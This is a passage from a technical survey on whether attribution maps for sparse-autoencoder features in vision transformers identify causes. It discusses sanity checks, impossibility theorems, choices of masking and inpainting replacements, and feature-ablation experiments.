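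Saralajew and colleagues also built a model in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The highest-scoring patch is therefore where the evidence is, and no attribution is needed. With the usual species labels, this patch lay near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail. With labels for individual images, the figures were 59% and 46%. Using local evidence guarantees that the map shows the right location, but the concept can still have the wrong name.

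In a further test, they blurred the body part that belonged to each concept. A concept embedding model's score for the concept fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. The same blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the missing part did affect the model's predictions, though it barely changed the concept scores.

SAE features have no names or regions until someone assigns them, but once a feature has a name, researchers can apply the same masking test to it. For "Knight Armor", they would hide the armour in one copy of the image and an equally large part of the scene in another, and compare the drops in activation. The test does not work for "Green Image" if the feature depends on the whole picture, because such a concept has no outside region to hide, as Raman and colleagues point out.

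## Whether attribution identifies causes

Hiding the armour in a picture of a knight and measuring a feature's activation again is an experiment, because it compares two versions of the image. An attribution map instead divides up the activation that one version produced. Han and colleagues still wrote that attribution identifies the patches that "causally drive" a feature's activation.

### What a causal claim requires

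To say that a region caused an activation is to say something about a different image: had this region been different and the rest of the picture the same, the activation would have been different. Let x be the image, R the region, r the content that replaces it, and x[R→r] the edited image. The effect of the edit on feature k is

Δ(R, r) = f_k(x) − f_k(x[R→r])

Here f_k can be the activation at one token or the sum over all tokens. "The pills caused the activation" means that Δ is large when r is, for example, bare floor.

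Anyone can run a vision model on the edited image and read off Δ exactly, whereas a doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug. But there are far too many possible edits to try, and nothing in the image determines which r is the right comparison. Replacing the pills with buttons might barely lower the activation, and this would not contradict a large fall when bare floor replaces them.

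The usual kinds of evidence differ in how much they tell us about Δ:

| Evidence | What the researcher changes | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map | Nothing | The feature fires at this token |
| Gradient | Each pixel, by a vanishingly small amount | How fast the activation responds to a slight change |
| Propagated relevance | Nothing (a rule divides the activation) | The patch's share under that rule |
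| Removal of one region | The region, by a large amount | Whether the activation depends on the region, given the replacement and the rest of the image |
| Joint removal | Several regions, together and separately | Which regions are needed and which can stand in for one another |

A gradient describes the effect of a real but very small change to the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for small enough changes, the gradient always distinguishes an input that matters from one that does not. Propagated relevance did better than the plain gradient in the insertion tests on CLIP features, so it may be a better guide to large changes in practice, but the propagation rule itself does not imply anything about an edited image.

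Integrated Gradients and Shapley values use many altered images, but they average the results into one score per patch, so the effect of any particular edit can't be recovered from that score.

### From computation to cause

The reasoning behind a causal reading of an attribution map goes roughly like this:

1. The model computed the activation from the pixels.
2. The attribution method shows how much of the activation came from each patch.
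3. If much of the activation came from a patch, changing the patch would have changed the activation.
4. So the highlighted patches caused the activation.

The model computed the activation from all the pixels, which were its only information about the picture. In a vision transformer, every patch can affect every token from the first layer on, so knowing that the activation came from the pixels isn't enough to single out the pills. That depends on the rest of the argument.

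The claim about how much came from each patch assumes that a definite amount exists. Each term in a sum contributes its own value, but a product has no definite division among its factors, and attention multiplies weights by values. For the same calculation in the four-patch example, AttnLRP gave patch A 1.71 and patch D 0.21, while CP-LRP gave A the full 3 and D nothing.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared these two treatments of attention by dividing the total relevance by the class score it was meant to explain. The relevance summed to 29% of the score with AttnLRP's treatment and 82% with CP-LRP's. Some loss is expected with AttnLRP because its softmax rule sends part of the relevance to a bias term, but *HiLRP* still calls the result a "contrast-enhanced heuristic" rather than a decomposition of the score. AttnLRP's maps were nevertheless better at locating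 the object on a standard vision transformer, so a map can look more convincing while accounting for less of the class score.

Attribution shares that add up to the full activation would not establish causes either. In that example, CP-LRP assigns all the evidence at token D to patch A, and its shares add up correctly. But changing patch D removed 80% of the activation, because D's query directed the attention to A.

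### Does the map depend on the model at all?

A map that shows where an activation came from must at least change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps for this in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

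The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily have taken them for good explanations, because people expect the evidence to be at an object's edges.

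In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the maps still resembled the originals, but with the signs included, the rank correlation with the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

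This matters for SAE features because Kim and colleagues reduce the scores in each patch to a vector length, which removes the signs. The 2018 tests did not include AttnLRP, but this method also multiplies inputs by a modified gradient, so its unsigned maps could keep the outline of an object for the same reason. One could check this by randomizing the transformer layers below the SAE encoder, leaving the encoder unchanged, and seeing whether the maps change.

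*Disentangling Visual Transformers* ran the weight test on its own transformer variant and found little similarity between the maps before and after. But the outcome can depend on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks to label only one object in pictures that contained more than one. On these tasks Guided Backpropagation passed, as did the plain gradient, because its maps fell on the object that determined the label. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, nearly any map will fall on that object, whether or not the network is trained.

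Failing the checks is a good reason to reject a method for a given task. Many wrong maps can still pass, because the checks show only that a map depends on the weights.

### The impossibility theorems

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from a patch's share to what would happen if the patch changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference fails in general for methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP.

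A single input is enough to see the problem. Let u be the amount of some content in the image, with u = 1 in the picture and u = 0 in the baseline. Completeness then forces the score to equal F(1) − F(0). Here are three possible features:

| Activation F(u) | At the baseline | In the image | Score | Slope at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 + 2\|u − 0.5\| | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| min(2, 4u) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

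The constant feature and the V-shaped one both score 0, but slightly increasing u raises only the V-shaped one. The constant feature and the one that levels off behave identically near the image, but the first scores 0 and the second scores 2. The score depends on how the function behaves at the baseline, which may be unrelated to how it behaves near the image.

The general theorem treats the researcher as someone choosing between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". The researcher sees only the attribution. Specificity is the guaranteed probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any complete and linear method,

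specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so it reaches this limit. For any score and any behaviour near the image, the proof constructs a model with that score and that behaviour. It requires the baseline to lie outside this neighbourhood of the image and the class of models to include simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent.

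These guarantees cover the worst model in the class, and attribution might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested convolutional networks, training ten on each of three collections of small images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attribution predicted the direction of the effect, or whether it predicted if the effect would be noticeable. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing. So did the plain gradient and two other local methods, although these three sometimes did well on tabular data.

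It is much harder to attribute an output to a single pixel than to a patch, because changing one pixel slightly may barely affect the output, whereas a patch of 14 by 14 pixels can contain an eye or a pill. The insertion tests show that attribution contains information about large changes to patches, so the theorem doesn't make the maps of SAE features worthless. But it does mean that the axioms alone can't justify a causal reading, which has to be supported by tests on the model in question.

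The theorem also doesn't cover replacing a patch with baseline content, the edit researchers usually care about, because the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. Completeness ties the sum of the scores to the effect of replacing the whole image, but it doesn't tie any one score to the effect of replacing one patch. In the picture with two cats, Integrated Gradients gives each cat a score of 0.5, even though removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

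*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) traces the problem to explanations that give each input its own score. It proves that such attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed. For the two cats, a useful statement would be that the activation needs at least one of the pair.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it many times. Suppose one in ten random changes to a region would reveal that the feature depends on it. The chance of missing the dependence in n tries is 0.9ⁿ, so 22 tries have a 90% chance of finding it. The number of runs needed rises quickly when several inputs can vary together. In their example, detecting with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs.

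### Do faithful maps exist for vision transformers?

An attribution method's success on one architecture is weak evidence that it will work on another, so scores that match the effects of edits on one kind of network may not do so on others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, from a ResNet to several recent transformer designs. It ranked the methods that ran on every network by how often the brightest pixel of the map fell within a box around the object. The rankings for different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

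Highlighting the object is a poor test of causation, because a network may use the background. Faithfulness correlation is a more direct test. It changes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls most for the sets with the highest total attribution scores. Both 2026 benchmarks found that it hardly separated good methods from bad ones. *HiLRP* explains that the networks are robust, so masking an important region often barely changes the prediction.

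The settings in *Does Explainability Transfer?* probably contributed to its result. It altered 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, using 20 sets per image, and it limits its conclusion to this configuration. Robustness is still an obstacle to causal claims, because a region that can be hidden without effect may be either irrelevant or redundant, and only removing it together with other regions can show which.

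### From "causal" to "concept-anchored"

The researchers who brought attribution to SAE features in vision have become more cautious. In 2025 they called their method Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). They wrote that the attribution map measures how much each patch caused the activation, and they labelled the insertion test "causality validation".

In the 2026 paper, CAFE stands for Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. Kim and colleagues now call the highlighted patches "attributional evidence" and the insertion test a "quantitative faithfulness evaluation". They describe the framework as offering plausible explanations "rather than claiming formal causal identification", and they list "interventional probes" as future work to strengthen the attributions.

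The procedure is essentially the same in both papers, but the claim about its output has changed. The newer wording fits the evidence better, although the 2026 paper still refers to pixels that "truly drive" a token's state, which a reader could take as the older claim.

The insertion test is an intervention, so the 2025 wording had some basis. But the test shows only that the highlighted patches can produce the activation on a nearly blank image.

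### Attribution as a shortlist

Attribution maps are useful even if we don't read them causally, because they can suggest which patches to test. An image of 256 patches contains 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million sets of three, too many to test for every feature. If attribution narrows the search to ten patches, there are only 45 pairs to test, and 1,024 forward passes cover every combination of the ten. AttnLRP needs only a single backward pass to compute the attribution.

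On this view, a map that highlights a patch with no effect only wastes some time, because the experiment that follows will reveal the error. Missing a cause is more serious, because a patch left off the shortlist is never tested. For example, the plain gradient gives both cats a score of zero when the feature is saturated, so neither would be on the shortlist. Including a random sample of low-scoring patches in the experiment would show how often attribution misses a cause.

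Stevens and colleagues similarly say that Grad-CAM generates hypotheses about a prediction but provides no natural way to test them. They compare interventions on a model to experiments in which geneticists disable a gene. Attribution is useful for proposing hypotheses even when its scores are inexact.

### What should replace the region?

Testing the shortlist means choosing the replacement r, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose that a feature's activation is ReLU(e − 0.5), where e is the evidence that reaches the token, and that the pills supply e = 3. The activation is then 2.5. The table gives invented but plausible results for four ways of removing the pills:

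| Intervention | Evidence left | Activation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank the region | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Blur it, leaving pale round spots | 1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Inpaint it, producing buttons | 2 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Swap the pills' tokens halfway through the model | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |

None of these figures is a mistake. Each is the exact effect of a different change.

Blanking is the most common choice. *What Helps—and What Hurts*, for example, sets patches to zero one by one. This removes all the content of a patch but adds a flat square with sharp edges, which the model rarely saw in training. Large vision transformers tend to form their high-norm tokens on uniform patches, so a blank area could attract such tokens and disturb features unrelated to the hidden object.

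Blurring avoids hard edges but keeps the colours and rough layout, so the test is almost useless for a feature that responds to colour. "Green Image" would probably stay active if someone blurred every tree in the picture, and the small drop in activation would show only that the feature doesn't need fine detail.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap left by a removed object with plausible content. The edited picture looks natural, so it resembles the images the vision model was trained on. But the inpainting model infers the missing content from the surroundings, and next to an open medicine bottle it may well paint more pills. The activation would then stay high, and a careless researcher would conclude that pills don't affect it. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that the object is gone and trying several fills. Inpainting may also change shadows or textures that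 the researcher meant to keep.

Researchers can also swap internal activations between two runs of the model without changing the image, which language-model researchers call an interchange intervention. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that transfers part of a language model's internal state from a question about Tokyo to one about Paris. If that part represents the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give the same answers to other questions about Paris.

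For "Despair", one could photograph the same floor with and without the pills, then copy the tokens of the affected patches from the run without pills into the run with them. The model really produced every copied token, although the combination may be new to it. At the input, the swap is equivalent to pasting in the patches. Halfway through the model, attention has already copied some of the evidence to other tokens, where the swap can't remove it. Later swaps therefore give less information about the image region and more about the token.

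Swapping can separate the ways a patch affects a feature. Editing the image cannot, because an edit to a patch changes its query, key and value all at once. In the four-patch example, changing only A's value vector would test whether the feature depends on A's content, and changing only D's query would test whether D directs the attention.

Researchers who compare attribution methods sometimes average results over several replacements, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, average-coloured and blurred ones. Averaging prevents a method from scoring best only because it suits one replacement, but it hides any disagreement between the results. For a claim about a particular feature, the separate results are more useful. If the activation falls under blanking, inpainting and an early swap, the conclusion doesn't depend on the side effects of any one of them.

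Joint removal makes the problem of unnatural images worse, and insertion is the extreme case because it starts from an empty image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that maps optimized directly for insertion can score very well by making the model use computational paths that the original image does not support. The model then recovers its output for reasons that played no part in the original prediction.

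### The cause of a feature and its effect

Everything so far concerns what makes a feature fire. Many papers that call SAE features causal mean that the features influence the model's output, which is a different claim that rests on separate evidence.

Stevens and colleagues ran experiments of this kind. In one, a classifier built on CLIP labels a picture as a blue jay. The researchers select the bird's wing, and the SAE returns a feature whose example images suggest "blue feathers". When they suppress the feature, the prediction shifts to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This direct intervention shows that the feature affected the prediction for this image.

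The result also gives some support to the name "blue feathers", since removing the feature had the effect expected from removing blue feathers. But the experiment, like any edit to a feature, doesn't show which pixels produced the activation. The outcome would have been the same whether the feature fired on the wing because of the wing's colour or because attention had brought in information from the head.

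A clear description of a feature also doesn't guarantee that the feature has a stable effect. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature from a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. They compared each result with the model's output when it ran on the SAE's full reconstruction, so that errors in the reconstruction would not count as effects of the feature.

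Hoang and colleagues tested three types of SAE and found that, in all of them, few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. They distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as the country of a city, from features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. Features tied to fixed information more often had effects with some structure, though usually along several directions, while features that support an operation mostly had scattered effects. This makes sense, because a feature that helps to copy a word does the same job each time but favours "apple" in one text and "river" in another, so no single change in the output describes it.

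Vision features may behave differently, and most published edits to them are selected examples, which can't show how consistent the effects are. The effects of the "Three" feature could plausibly vary from image to image. If it represents number, its effect on a caption should depend on whether the picture shows three dogs or three balls.

An experiment could test whether the input that activates a feature also affects the prediction through that feature. For the blue jay, researchers would recolour the plumage grey and check that the "blue feathers" feature's activation falls and the prediction changes. They would then keep the grey picture, restore the feature to its original value at the tokens where it had fired, and run the rest of the model. If the prediction returns to blue jay, the feature carries much of the influence of the blue pixels. If it doesn't, the colour must act largely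 through other features, even though this feature responds to blue and suppressing it changes the prediction. Effects in the language model varied greatly between contexts, so the test would need to be repeated on pictures of other birds and in other settings.
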